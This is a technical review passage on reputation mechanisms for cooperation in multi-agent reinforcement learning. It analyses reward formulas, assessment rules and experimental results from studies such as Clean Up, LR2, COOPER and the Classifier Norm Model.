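Altruism, guilt and envy all depend on what other agents earn. McKee and colleagues built agents that respond instead to what others contribute. Each agent compares its own recent contribution with the group's average and loses reward if the two differ, with a far larger penalty for contributing less than the average than for contributing more. No other agent need treat it differently because of its record of contributions, which matters only because the designer made it part of the agent's reward.

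### Keeping up with the group

If c is the agent's own contribution and c̄ is the group's average, the added reward is

−a × max(c̄ − c, 0) − b × max(c − c̄, 0).

The first term penalizes an agent for contributing less than average, and represents a dislike of having a worse reputation than its peers. The second penalizes it for contributing more than average, and represents a dislike of being taken advantage of. McKee and colleagues sampled a between 2.4 and 3.0 and b between 0.16 and 0.20 for each agent, so a unit of shortfall lowers the agent's reward about 15 times as much as a unit of excess. The formula has the same form as inequity aversion, but compares contributions instead of rewards.

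The table applies it to the five-player public goods game, counting the agent itself in the average. The last column uses a = 2.7 and b = 0.18, and includes the 0.4 that an agent always loses by contributing.

| Other agents contributing | Added reward for contributing | Added reward for keeping | Net gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8b | 0 | −0.54 |
| 1 | −0.6b | −0.2a | 0.03 |
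| 2 | −0.4b | −0.4a | 0.61 |
| 3 | −0.2b | −0.6a | 1.18 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.8a | 1.76 |

If the other four contribute, an agent that keeps its unit gains 0.4 and loses 0.8a, so contributing gives it a higher reward when a is above 0.5. If nobody else contributes, contributing lowers an agent's reward by 0.4 + 0.8b, however large a is. When a is above 0.5, the game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where everyone contributes and one where nobody does. With an altruism weight above 1/2, only the first is stable.

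The outcome depends on how likely the learners are to contribute at the start. If all five contribute with the same probability, they move towards full contribution when that probability is above (0.5 + b)/(a + b). With a = 2.7 and b = 0.18, this tipping point is 24%, so learners that start by contributing half the time end up cooperating. With a = 0.6 it is 87%, and the same learners end up free riding. For them to cooperate, b also has to be smaller than a, because if the two penalties were equal, the tipping point would be above 50% however large they were.

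These numbers are only illustrative. In Clean Up, c, the agent's record of cleaning, rises by 1 at each step in which the agent cleans and keeps 97% of its value from one step to the next. If the agent stops cleaning, c halves in about 23 steps, and an episode lasts 1,000.

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a rewritten account of the same experiment, argues that the added reward works mainly by helping agents discover cleaning. Untrained agents sometimes clean by accident. When this happens, agents that clean less than the average lose much more reward than those that clean more, so the group's cleaning tends to rise. This explanation fits the finding that the added reward is small by the end of training.

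They also describe the design as a model of competitive altruism, the idea that people compete to look more generous than their peers. The formula does not quite fit that description, because an agent loses reward for cleaning more than average. It does best by cleaning exactly the average amount, which is closer to conformity than to competition.

### Agents and people in Clean Up

McKee and colleagues compared an identifiable condition, in which agents received a measure of one another's recent cleaning, with an anonymous condition, in which heavy noise corrupted that measure. They trained a separate population of 120 agents for each condition, drawing five at a time to play together, and gave every agent 100 million steps of experience. They then split each population into 24 groups of five and recorded seven episodes per group.

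They also recruited 120 people, again in groups of five. Every group played seven episodes in each condition, and half the groups began with the anonymous one. In the identifiable condition, players had different colours and saw a bar for each member showing how much that person had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players looked alike and people saw only their own bar. Each point earned them half a penny.

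The table gives averages per episode. F measures the difference between the two conditions relative to the variation they do not explain. All eight differences are significant at p < 0.0001.

| Measure | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | F | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | 1,090.7 | 396 | 337 | 199.4 |
| Collective return | 604 | 339 | 2,030.3 | 1,227 | 982 | 89.4 |
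| Territoriality | 0.42 | 0.58 | 432.0 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 138.4 |
| Turn-taking | 0.75 | 0.56 | 758.3 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 29.4 |

Territoriality is high when members clean separate parts of the river. Turn-taking is 0 if one member makes every trip to the river and 1 if all five rotate strictly.

All four measures moved in the same direction for agents and people. The collective return rose by 78% for agents and 25% for people, but the sizes of the changes are harder to compare because the two groups played with different fines and different rates of pollution and apple growth. Apples kept growing until pollution covered 60% of the river in the human version and 32% in the agents' version.

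Anonymity affects the agents almost by design, because they calculate their added reward from the information that the anonymous condition corrupts. The experiment therefore compares a working reputation reward with a damaged one, which gives good evidence that the reward makes agents clean but much weaker evidence about why people clean. People who can see who is cleaning may care about looking bad, but they may also want to return a favour or fine those who don't clean.

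A questionnaire gives some direct support for the first motive. On a seven-point scale, people's concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.03 when they were identifiable and 1.82 when they were anonymous. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues claim only that no other learning model has yet reproduced the effect of anonymity, not that reputation explains human cooperation in Clean Up. Inequity-averse agents, for instance, respond to how much others earn and not to who earns it, so hiding identities should not affect them.

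The evidence that people took turns is thin, which weakens a result that could have been more telling because nobody designed the agents to take turns. If a randomly chosen member made each trip to the river, the turn-taking score would average about 0.59. People scored 0.58 when anonymous and 0.62 when identifiable, so identifiable people may have shared the trips more evenly without rotating. The agents' score of 0.75 is well above chance. Lower territoriality may also be partly a by-product of more cleaning, because members who spend longer in the river cross one another's paths more often.

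Groups that took turns more tended to earn more. In a statistical breakdown, turn-taking accounted for 124 of the 265 points that agents gained from being identifiable, and 71 of the 245 points that people gained.

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easy to learn. A cleaner's return to the orchard is a reliable cue for another agent to go and clean, because apples will soon run short if none does. Agents that move at random, however, hardly ever keep to five separate territories, so they never find out that territories would work. The fading record probably helps too, since it puts an agent that has just cleaned above the average and those still eating apples below it.

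The designers decided that cleaning counts toward reputation and supplied the measurements, so the agents did not have to learn this. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues list this shared knowledge of the norm as a limitation.

### Ratings from neighbours

Agents can also learn for themselves whom to think well of. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent two policies, one for deciding whether to cooperate and another for rating its neighbours between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation P is a running average of the ratings it receives. Under their method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), the agent learns from

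[β + (1 − β) × P] × environment reward.

At β = 1, the agent is selfish. At β = 0.6, an agent with a perfect reputation learns from its full reward, while an agent with the worst reputation learns from 60% of it.

Suppose that neighbours in the public goods game accurately rate contributors 1 and free riders 0. If the other four agents contribute, the reward a contributor learns from is 3 and a free rider's is 3.4β, so contributing pays when β is below 0.88. If nobody else contributes, the rewards are 0.6 and β, so contributing pays when β is below 0.6. Full contribution is therefore the only stable outcome when β is below 0.6, while full contribution and full free riding are both stable when β is between 0.6 and 0.88.

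An agent learns to rate its neighbours by considering how its ratings change their later behaviour and whether that behaviour benefits the agent. It compares its reward from one neighbour with its average reward across all of them. The printed formula sums these differences over all neighbours, which always gives zero, so the comparison can only be useful one neighbour at a time. A penalty also discourages the agent from rating a neighbour differently than others do.

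Ren and colleagues placed 400 agents on a square grid whose opposite edges join up. Each agent chose one action per step and played it against its four neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns T and the cooperator S. Besides prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts, they tested the snowdrift game, in which it pays to do the opposite of one's partner. The table shows how often agents cooperated after training.

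| Game | T, S | Agents see past actions only | Agents see reputations, reward unchanged | LR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.1, −0.1 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.3, −0.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Snowdrift | 1.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Snowdrift | 1.3, 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 0.9, −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Stag hunt | 0.7, −0.3 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

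In five of the six games, agents that could see reputations cooperated almost as much without the reputation reward as with it. The reward made a large difference only in the harsher prisoner's dilemma, where the cooperation rate was zero without it.

The formula explains much of what happened on the grid. If T = 1.33, S = −0.33 and ratings are again assumed to be perfect, an agent with β = 0.5 gets more reward from cooperating than from defecting when at least two of its four neighbours cooperate. At β = 0.6 at least three must cooperate, and at β = 0.7 all four must. In the appendix to their paper, Ren and colleagues report average cooperation at T = 1.33 of 0.98, 0.55 and 0.04 for these three values of β. Cooperation survives in clusters because it is the more rewarding choice only among other cooperators. In their runs, cooperation fell at first, while agents were still learning to rate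 one another, and then spread outwards from the remaining clusters.

When the reward is negative, multiplying it makes the loss larger for agents with better reputations, so the best-regarded agents have the most reason to stop cooperating. With the same payoffs, a cooperator surrounded by four defectors earns −1.32. At β = 0.6 it learns from −1.32 if its reputation is perfect, but from only −0.79 if its reputation is 0. These payoffs make the reward negative only for a cooperator with no cooperating neighbours. At S = −1, the lowest value that Ren and colleagues allow, it is also negative for a cooperator with one.

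Fines would have the same problem, because they would have less effect on agents in bad standing, who most deserve them. If LR2 agents with β = 0.6 played the version of Clean Up with fines of 50, an agent in good standing would feel the full 50 and an agent in bad standing only 30.

A designer could avoid negative rewards by adding a constant to every payoff, but this changes how strong the incentive is. Adding 1 to each payoff in the example does not change the underlying dilemma. But with β = 0.6, a well-regarded cooperator among four defectors would now learn from a reward of 2.68 and a badly regarded defector in the same position from 2.4, so cooperating would bring the higher reward even there. A given β therefore means little unless one also knows the payoffs' zero point. McKee and colleagues add their penalty instead of multiplying by it, so it does not have this problem.

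Learning the ratings instead of fixing them in advance seems to have contributed little to cooperation. When a fixed rule rated all cooperation good and all defection bad, Ren and colleagues found average cooperation of 0.80 at T = 1.30 and 0.53 at T = 1.33. LR2 reached 0.82 and 0.55. Three more elaborate fixed rules did worse in these two games. But the most lenient of them beat LR2 when T was higher, with 0.42 against 0.33 at T = 1.35 and 0.37 against 0.15 at T = 1.37. With LR2, however, nobody needs to tell the agents which behaviour is good. LR2 worked best when agents gave a little weight to agreeing with others' ratings. In the harshest game in which Ren and colleagues varied this weight, giving agreement as much weight as reward produced the least cooperation.

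LR2 also depends on agents having few partners. At T = 1.30, average cooperation was 0.97 with three neighbours, 0.82 with four and 0.01 with eight. In a population that mixed at random, it was 0.99 with four opponents per round and zero with eight. The formula doesn't predict this drop, since the fraction of partners that must cooperate is about the same however many there are. With more partners, agents probably have trouble learning whom to rate highly, or learning from the ratings.

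Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, object to rewarding reputation. They argue that the designer has to assume in advance that a high reputation is desirable, and has to balance the reputation reward carefully against the environment reward. The fall in cooperation from 0.98 to 0.04 as β rises from 0.5 to 0.7 supports their point about balancing the rewards.

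Other designs change where reputation comes from or what it affects. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) built agents that use a fixed rule to score the behaviour they observe in others, then average their opinions with those of agents within a set distance. The group's opinion of an agent then becomes part of that agent's reward. The distance over which agents shared opinions affected cooperation in both a prisoner's dilemma with changing groups and Harvest. In Harvest, gossip also raised environment rewards and made agents more peaceful. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), agents with a high reputation give more weight to information from their neighbours when learning, while those with a low reputation rely mostly on their own experience.

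### Playing against a copy

An agent can also judge its own conduct by how it would fare against itself. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) makes this test part of the reward. Its agents meet in random pairs, usually in a population of ten. An agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives its partner 5. Every agent has a public label, good or bad, which a central observer updates by a fixed assessment rule. An agent sees its partner's label before it acts.

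After each encounter the agent has earned a payoff U. It then works out S, the payoff it would get if its current policy played against a copy of itself with the same label. This imaginary game has no effect on anyone's reputation. The agent learns from

(1 − α) × U + α × S.

Here α is the weight on the self-encounter. Anastassacos and colleagues print the formula with the two weights swapped, but they call α the level of introspection and report that the environment's signal disappears at α = 1, which fits only the version above. Song and colleagues use this reward as a baseline and repeat the printed formula, so a higher α in their paper means less introspection.

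An agent that always cooperates gives up 1 in the real encounter compared with one that always defects, but it would earn 4 against its copy, where the defector would earn nothing. Cooperating is better when α is above 0.2. The incentive is the same as if the agent met a copy of itself with probability α. Biologists use a similar idea, called assortative matching, to explain how cooperation can evolve. Unlike an altruistic agent, this one doesn't need to know what others earn, only its own policy and the game's payoffs.

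Without the added reward, agents trained by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, ended up defecting and ignoring the labels. Even when cooperating gave the partner 10 instead of 5, cooperation reached only about 40%. With the added reward, cooperation peaked at α = 0.8 and fell to roughly half at α = 1. Anastassacos and colleagues attribute the fall to noise. The noise probably arises because S depends on the agent's whole policy and is therefore the same whichever action the agent has just taken. At α = 1, the agent has no other information about which action was better.

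Introspection produced at most about 75% cooperation, because it gives agents a reason to cooperate but doesn't determine what the labels mean. Some agents learned to cooperate only with partners labelled good, and others only with partners labelled bad. Anastassacos and colleagues then added fixed agents that always cooperated with good partners and defected against bad ones, which gave the learners a rule to coordinate on. By themselves, fixed agents had to make up about 20% of the population to bring about cooperation. With α = 0.6, 5% was enough for at least 90% cooperation.

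Those results depend on the central observer assigning labels sensibly. When the agents also had to learn to assign the labels, cooperation among the learners reached only 30% with fixed agents making up half the population. Adding the self-encounter reward at α = 0.6 raised it to 80%.

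## Reputation as public information that partners act on

Rewarding an agent for its reputation gives it a reason to maintain that reputation even if no other agent sees it. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argues that designers can instead leave the reward unchanged and have the system publish every agent's reputation. An agent that wants help from later partners then has a selfish reason to keep a good reputation. Because nobody has to control the agents' rewards, the approach could work among agents built by different people.

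The mechanism is called indirect reciprocity because an agent that helps another is helped in return by third parties who know about it. Researchers usually study it in the donation game, where one agent, the donor, can give another, the recipient, a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. In some versions both agents act as donors at once, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

Meeting in pairs matters because it lets a donor refuse one agent without hurting anyone else. In the five-player public goods game, an agent that keeps its unit to punish one free rider also deprives each of the three contributors of 0.6.

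### Judging an action

An assessment rule gives a donor a new reputation based on what it did. The simplest rules use two labels, good and bad. If the donor's new label depends on its action and on the recipient's label, there are four cases to decide and 16 possible rules. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) lists four of these rules that researchers often study.

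| Rule | Refuses a bad agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Helps a good agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shunning | bad | bad | bad | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Image scoring | bad | bad | good | good |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |

With 1 for good and 0 for bad, each row becomes a four-bit number, such as 1001 for stern judging and 0011 for image scoring.

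Suppose c = 1 and b = 5. Agent B has a bad label because it refused a good agent. Agent A, which has a good label, is the donor when it meets B. Afterwards A is the recipient and the donor is agent C, which helps good agents and refuses bad ones.

Under stern judging, A keeps its good label if it refuses to help B, and C then gives A 5. If A helps B, it pays 1, gets a bad label and receives nothing from C. Under image scoring, A pays 1 and receives 5 from C if it helps B. If A refuses, it gets a bad label and C gives it nothing, but C then gets a bad label too, for refusing A.

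Image scoring therefore penalizes agents for refusing to help bad partners, even though it depends on those refusals to work. A selfish agent has as much reason to help a bad partner as a good one, and if every agent helps everybody, B loses nothing by refusing. Simple standing and stern judging both avoid this problem, but simple standing would also let A keep its good label if it helped B. Under shunning, A gets a bad label for meeting B, whatever it does.

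### When a good label is worth its cost

Geng and colleagues worked out when learning agents will keep to such a system once they have reached it. They studied the "leading eight", a set of assessment rules that researchers had already found could sustain cooperation in evolutionary models. Each rule is paired with a way of acting on the labels, and the set includes stern judging and simple standing. Under all eight, a donor gets a good label for helping a good agent and a bad label for refusing to help one, and a good donor keeps its good label if it refuses to help a bad agent.

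An agent that refuses a good partner saves c now and loses b at its next encounter, which it values at γb. Cooperation is therefore stable if

γ > c/b.

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, any discount factor above 0.2 satisfies the condition. This assumes that agents always see each other's labels, that they rarely try random actions, and that everyone else already follows the rule.

For image scoring the condition is γq > c/b, where q is the probability that an agent sees its partner's label. An agent assumes a partner is good if it can't see the label. The condition holds only because Geng and colleagues made their agents refuse to help bad partners and let them learn only how to treat good ones. With that restriction and q = 0.9, 100 agents that started out refusing to help anybody learned to help good partners.

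Universal refusal is stable too, because a good label brings no benefit if nobody helps good agents. In Geng and colleagues' simulations, agents that started from universal refusal could still reach each of the leading eight. But we can't tell from the condition alone whether learners will reach them.

### Agreeing on labels

The Q-learners that Anastassacos and colleagues trained met this condition easily, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a c/b of 0.2. The central observer labelled them by stern judging, but without an added reward they cooperated barely more than agents under a rule that gives everyone a bad label. An evolutionary model, in which agents copy successful strategies, predicts as much as 70% to 75% cooperation for a population of about ten at the same benefit and cost.

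Anastassacos and colleagues explain the failure by saying that reputation turns a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. Good outcomes exist, but agents have to solve two coordination problems to reach them.

To cooperate through reputation, agents need to agree on what a label means. Under stern judging, a population can cooperate fully even if its agents reverse the usual convention, helping partners labelled "bad" and refusing those labelled "good". Agents that do this are always labelled "bad", so everyone gets help. An agent that refuses a "bad" partner becomes "good", and the others then refuse it. Either convention works if everyone shares it, but if ten agents split evenly between the two, each agent helps only those that share its convention, and only four encounters in nine are cooperative.

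The other problem is agreeing on how to assign labels without a central observer. Anastassacos and colleagues picked a random third agent to judge each encounter. The judge received no reward for judging well, and any benefit from informative labels came later and went mostly to others. Early in training, most agents learned not to cooperate with anyone, so the labels carried little information.

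In the runs where fixed agents and the self-encounter reward together raised cooperation to 80%, the agents settled on image scoring about 75% of the time. It may be easier to learn than stern judging because the judge can ignore the recipient's label. Image scoring discourages agents from refusing bad partners, but the fixed agents refused them regardless of the consequences for themselves.

### Learners that do cooperate

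Chiva Gil reports much better results with a central observer and no added reward. In a population of 500 Q-learners paired at random, stern judging and simple standing led to cooperation, while image scoring and shunning led to universal defection. Nobody forced these agents to refuse bad partners, so the failure of image scoring is to be expected from the example above.

Early in the successful runs, agents that discriminated between good and bad partners competed with agents that always defected. Once enough agents discriminated, the rest of the population quickly followed. This tipping point came sooner under stern judging than under simple standing.

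Chiva Gil attributes the difference from earlier results to the learning algorithm and to what the agents observe. Chiva Gil's agents saw both their own label and their partner's. Anastassacos and colleagues describe their learners' state as the partner's label alone, although the strategies they list also use the agent's own. A Q-learner estimates an action's value partly from the state that follows. If the state leaves out the agent's own label, the next state looks the same whether the agent helped or refused, and the agent has trouble learning that a good label leads to help later.

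The update rule also affected cooperation. Chiva Gil compared several algorithms under stern judging, with benefits of two to eight times the cost. Agents reached cooperation more easily when their updates were noisy, and when more frequent actions had a larger effect on what they learned.

Geng and colleagues' analysis of a stag hunt suggests why noise helps. Their learners average over a batch of experiences before each update, and a larger batch gives a steadier estimate. Learners with steady estimates stay in mutual defection if they start there, while those with noisy estimates sometimes overestimate the value of cooperation enough to try it for a while. The rate of escape falls exponentially with batch size, so doubling the batch roughly squares an already small rate. Noise can also push learners out of cooperation, but this is far less likely in the stag hunt they simulated. Reputation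 may therefore work better with noisier learners, even though they would look worse by the usual standards of training.

### Judging across groups

People often treat members of their own group differently from outsiders, and Smit and Santos asked what happens when learning agents can do the same. They divided a population into a majority of 90% and a minority of 10%. An assessment rule in their model consists of two four-bit tables, one for encounters within a group and one for encounters between groups, so there are 256 possible rules. Agents can also consider group membership when they decide whom to help. Smit and Santos checked all 65,536 combinations of a rule and a strategy for each group to see which were stable when b = 5 and c = 1.

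Fairness here is the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's. This ratio can be very low even when cooperation is high. In one kind of stable outcome, the majority helps only its own members and the minority helps nobody. About 81% of encounters are then cooperative, but the minority receives nothing.

If the majority always refuses, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members, whereas the majority can cooperate without the minority. This is probably because agents meet at random. When only minority agents reward a good label, a minority agent meets one of them in one encounter out of ten. The label is then worth about 0.5 per encounter, less than the payoff of 1 that an agent gives up to earn it. For a majority agent whose own group cooperates, the label is worth about 4.5.

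The rules that allowed both high cooperation and high fairness used stern judging or simple standing within groups, and either one between groups. A rule can therefore be stricter about one kind of encounter and still support a fair outcome, if agents ignore group membership when they choose whom to help. Image scoring destroyed cooperation when applied within groups but did little harm when applied only between them. About 82% of encounters are within a group, so the rule for those encounters determines most labels.

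Smit and Santos then trained 45 majority and 5 minority Q-learners. A recipient credited any help it received to its own most recent action as a donor, so the learning method linked an agent's conduct to how others treated it. When the benefit of help was ten times its cost, stern judging and its close variants came near the predicted levels of cooperation and fairness, but some other rules that should have worked did not. At lower benefits, even stern judging's success depended on how many agents initially tended to help good partners and refuse bad ones.

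### Learning the rule and the behaviour together

These central observers all follow a rule that somebody chose. Song and colleagues built COOPER (COOPeration with Emergent Reputation) to learn simultaneously how to rate others and how to act on the ratings. Each agent rates every other agent between −1 and 1 and shares its ratings with its neighbours in a network. The game pairs agents at random, so partners need not be neighbours, and each encounter has three stages.

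1. A gossip module combines the agent's ratings with those of its neighbours.
2. A policy chooses an action, using the partner's rating and an estimate of the agent's own standing.
3. An interaction module revises the partner's rating, using the last two encounters between the pair.

During training, the interaction module revises the rating before the policy learns from it. The learning signal passes back through the policy into both rating modules, so the ratings change to help the agent choose actions that earn more reward. The judges in Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment did not receive this kind of signal.

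Training minimizes the sum

environment loss + λ_conf × conformity loss + λ_ent × entropy loss.

The environment loss makes an action more likely if it brought more environment reward than expected. The conformity loss is the squared distance between the agent's ratings after gossip and its neighbours' average ratings. The entropy loss keeps the agent trying different actions. Song and colleagues set λ_conf, the weight on the conformity loss, to 0 when all agents used COOPER and to 0.5 when a COOPER agent joined a group with fixed rules. In the second case, the agent therefore learned from pressure to agree with its neighbours as well as from reward.

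In the main experiments, ten COOPER agents played a donation game with a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3. They cooperated most on a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have many links and most agents have few. They cooperated less on a small-world network, which has mostly local links and a few shortcuts, and least when every agent was linked to every other. The table shows how the result on scale-free networks changed with the set-up.

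| Set-up | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 agents, ratings start at 0, honest gossip | 0.726 |
| 30 agents | 0.398 |
| 60 agents | 0.336 |
| Ratings start at −1 | 0.56 |
| Ratings start at random values | 0.48 |
| Ratings start at 1 | 0.38 |
| Agents can misreport their ratings | 0.47 |

Song and colleagues suspect that gossip travels too slowly in larger groups. The average distance between two agents is about 1.6 links in a group of ten and about 3 in a group of 60. The larger groups also had no more training steps than the small one, so some of the drop may come from too little training. Cooperation fell markedly without the gossip rating module and never emerged without the interaction rating module.

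Ordinary learners trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, ended up defecting. COOPER also did better than LR2 and two methods in which an agent considers how its actions will affect what others learn. Its advantage was moderate in the Coin Game.

The comparison with LR2 is somewhat unfair, even though Song and colleagues lowered the cost to 0.1 for it. They appear to have used ratings from −1 to 1 in the LR2 formula, whereas Ren and colleagues used ratings from 0 to 1. With β = 0.5, an agent with the worst rating would then learn from none of its reward instead of half of it. Multiplying rewards by reputation also works badly when rewards are negative, as they are for a donor that gets no help in return.

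### Unfamiliar partners and an odd convention

Song and colleagues also placed single COOPER agents among nine agents with fixed rules. In one test, the nine helped only agents rated above 0.5. All ratings started at 0, so the nine would never have cooperated on their own. Each act of help raised the helper's rating by 0.25, so COOPER had to help the same agent about three times before it got help in return, unless gossip spread word of its help sooner. COOPER learned to do this. It also rated the others higher once they began to help, and when it occupied a hub of the network, these ratings spread until the others helped one another as well.

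In another test, COOPER faced two agents that always cooperated, two that required a rating above 0.5, and five that played tit-for-tat but refused partners with low ratings. Tit-for-tat agents copy their partner's last move. COOPER kept cooperating with the agents that checked ratings and cooperated slightly less with the two that didn't. An agent that learns only from its own reward will exploit agents that always cooperate as much as it can without losing the reputation it needs.

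COOPER earned more in these tests than PPO, LR2, a learner with stern judging and a learner with the self-encounter reward. But the fixed agents all raised ratings for cooperation and lowered them for defection. They differed in how they acted on those ratings, so the tests provide little evidence of how COOPER would perform under an unfamiliar assessment rule.

The convention that COOPER agents developed among themselves is further from ordinary reputation. When all ten agents were linked, an agent lowered its rating of a partner by about 1 after helping it and raised the rating by about 1 after refusing. It helped partners rated above −0.3 and refused those below −0.6. Two such agents alternate between helping each other and refusing each other, so they average 0.1 per encounter, half of what they would get by always cooperating.

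Song and colleagues argue that this pattern is stable because an agent that refuses out of turn gains 0.5 but loses 0.3 at the next encounter. Its total of 0.2 over two encounters is the same as it would have earned by keeping to the pattern. But an agent that always refuses does better. Its partner's rating of it depends only on the partner's own actions, so the partner keeps helping every other time, and the refuser averages 0.25 per encounter rather than 0.1. Under these simplified rules, the ratings track whose turn it is to help but don't protect against an agent that always refuses.

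### Reputation that changes how agents learn

Two other designs from 2026 use reputation to guide learning. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make an agent try random actions more often when its reputation is below its neighbours' average. With a baseline rate of 2% and the strongest setting, the rate ranges from about 0.1% for an agent with the best possible reputation among neighbours with the worst, to about 39% in the opposite case. Agents with poor reputations thus get more chances to discover cooperation, and those with good reputations seldom defect by accident. Reputation was also part of the learning reward in the main runs, but adjusting exploration still increased cooperation when Li and colleagues removed reputation from the reward.

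In *Emergence of cooperation*, each agent learns from a reward that mixes its own payoff with its neighbours' average payoff. The neighbours' average reputation sets the proportions, so it acts as an altruism weight that rises when they have cooperated. The paper instead describes reputation as a guide to how much an agent should learn from its neighbours' results. Agents cooperated fully when the gain from defecting was at most 0.42 per game, where mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 1. At 0.47, the same settings led to either high cooperation or universal defection, depending on the random starting conditions.

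## Paying agents to punish what their group punishes

Unlike withholding a contribution, fining can target a single agent. If the other four agents in the five-player public goods game each fine a free rider δ, the free rider earns 3.4 − 4δ by keeping its unit and 3 by contributing it. Contributing is therefore better when δ exceeds 0.1. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold. If only one agent imposes fines, its fine has to exceed 0.4.

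A selfish agent has little reason to fine anyone. If an agent loses 0.1 by imposing a fine, one that leaves the punishing to others avoids that loss and still benefits when the free rider reforms. This is known as the second-order free-rider problem. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) addresses it by giving agents an added reward for punishing. In its Classifier Norm Model (CNM), this reward depends on whether the group tends to punish the behaviour, not on whether the behaviour does harm.

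### From a public record to an added reward

A sanction is an act by which one agent shows disapproval of another and lowers the other's reward. In the worlds that Vinitsky and colleagues used, agents sanction one another with a short-range beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit within 50 steps takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the world for another 25 steps. Firing the beam doesn't lower an agent's own reward, but the agent can't move in the same step.

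An agent has a sanctioning opportunity whenever its beam is ready and another agent is within range. Zapping the other agent counts as disapproval, and doing anything else counts as approval, even if the agent was just busy eating. For each opportunity, a public record stores what the agent could see and whether it fired. Du and colleagues liken the record to gossip that reaches everyone. Agents don't need to know one another's rewards, but the designer has to tell them which acts are sanctions.

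Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability Ψ that an agent in that position would zap. Training minimizes the loss

−(1/M) × Σ [z log Ψ + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ)],

where M is the number of opportunities and z is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it didn't. Confident mistakes are expensive. A prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum if the agent fired and 2.30 if it did not.

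Agents pass up far more opportunities to zap than they take, so Vinitsky and colleagues sample 32 zaps and 1,024 opportunities without one in each training batch, and average the loss over each set separately. Suppose agents zap free riders at 4% of opportunities and contributors at 2%, and meet both equally often. If the loss were averaged over all opportunities together, the classifier's best predictions would be 0.04 and 0.02. With separate averages, they are about 0.57 and 0.40. An output above 0.5 means that agents punish a behaviour more than average, even if they seldom punish it.

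The added reward compares the agent's action with its classifier's output.

| Agent's action | Output 0.5 or higher | Output below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes | +α | −β |
| Does anything else | 0 | 0 |

In the example, an agent gains α for zapping a free rider and loses β for zapping a contributor, even though hardly anyone was punishing either. As agents respond to these rewards, the difference between 4% and 2% grows. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. An agent loses nothing by failing to punish, so only the bonus encourages it to join in.

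The classifier's output also goes into the network that chooses the agent's actions, so the agent doesn't have to work out separately whom to zap. It still has to learn separately how to behave, because no added reward depends on whether its own conduct would be punished. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, a 2024 paper, distinguishes between sanctions as evidence that a norm exists and sanctions as a motive to comply. CNM agents use the evidence to decide whom to punish, but they learn to comply mainly by being punished themselves.

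*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) puts more weight on the audience. It proposes that merely seeing or hearing about a sanction makes people more likely to follow the norm. Current language models are poor at this kind of learning. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated communities that each enforced a hidden, arbitrary norm. The best model completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after they were sanctioned, but learned little from seeing others sanctioned.

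### Fines that deter contributing

In the public goods game, the incentive to contribute depends on what the classifier has learned. Suppose a fine takes 0.2 from its target and 0.1 from the agent that imposes it, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.4. If the classifiers predict punishment for free riders, each agent gains a net 0.1 in learning reward for every free rider it fines, and would lose 0.5 for fining a contributor. When the other four agents contribute, a free rider fined by all of them gets 3.4 − 0.8 = 2.6, less than the 3 it would get by contributing.

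If the classifiers instead predict punishment for contributors, agents gain the same 0.1 by fining them. A contributor then gets 2.2 and a free rider 3.4, so the gap in favour of free riding grows from 0.4 to 1.2. Once every agent complies with its group's norm, the fines stop in both groups, and the group that punished free riders earns 15 per round while the group that punished contributors earns 5.

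CNM does not favor one of these norms over another, because neither the classifier nor the added reward depends on the group's earnings. The outcome depends on whom the agents happened to punish more often early in training. Agents can punish the wrong targets. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), language-model agents of several sizes punished higher contributors more than lower ones.

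### Planting berries and cleaning rivers

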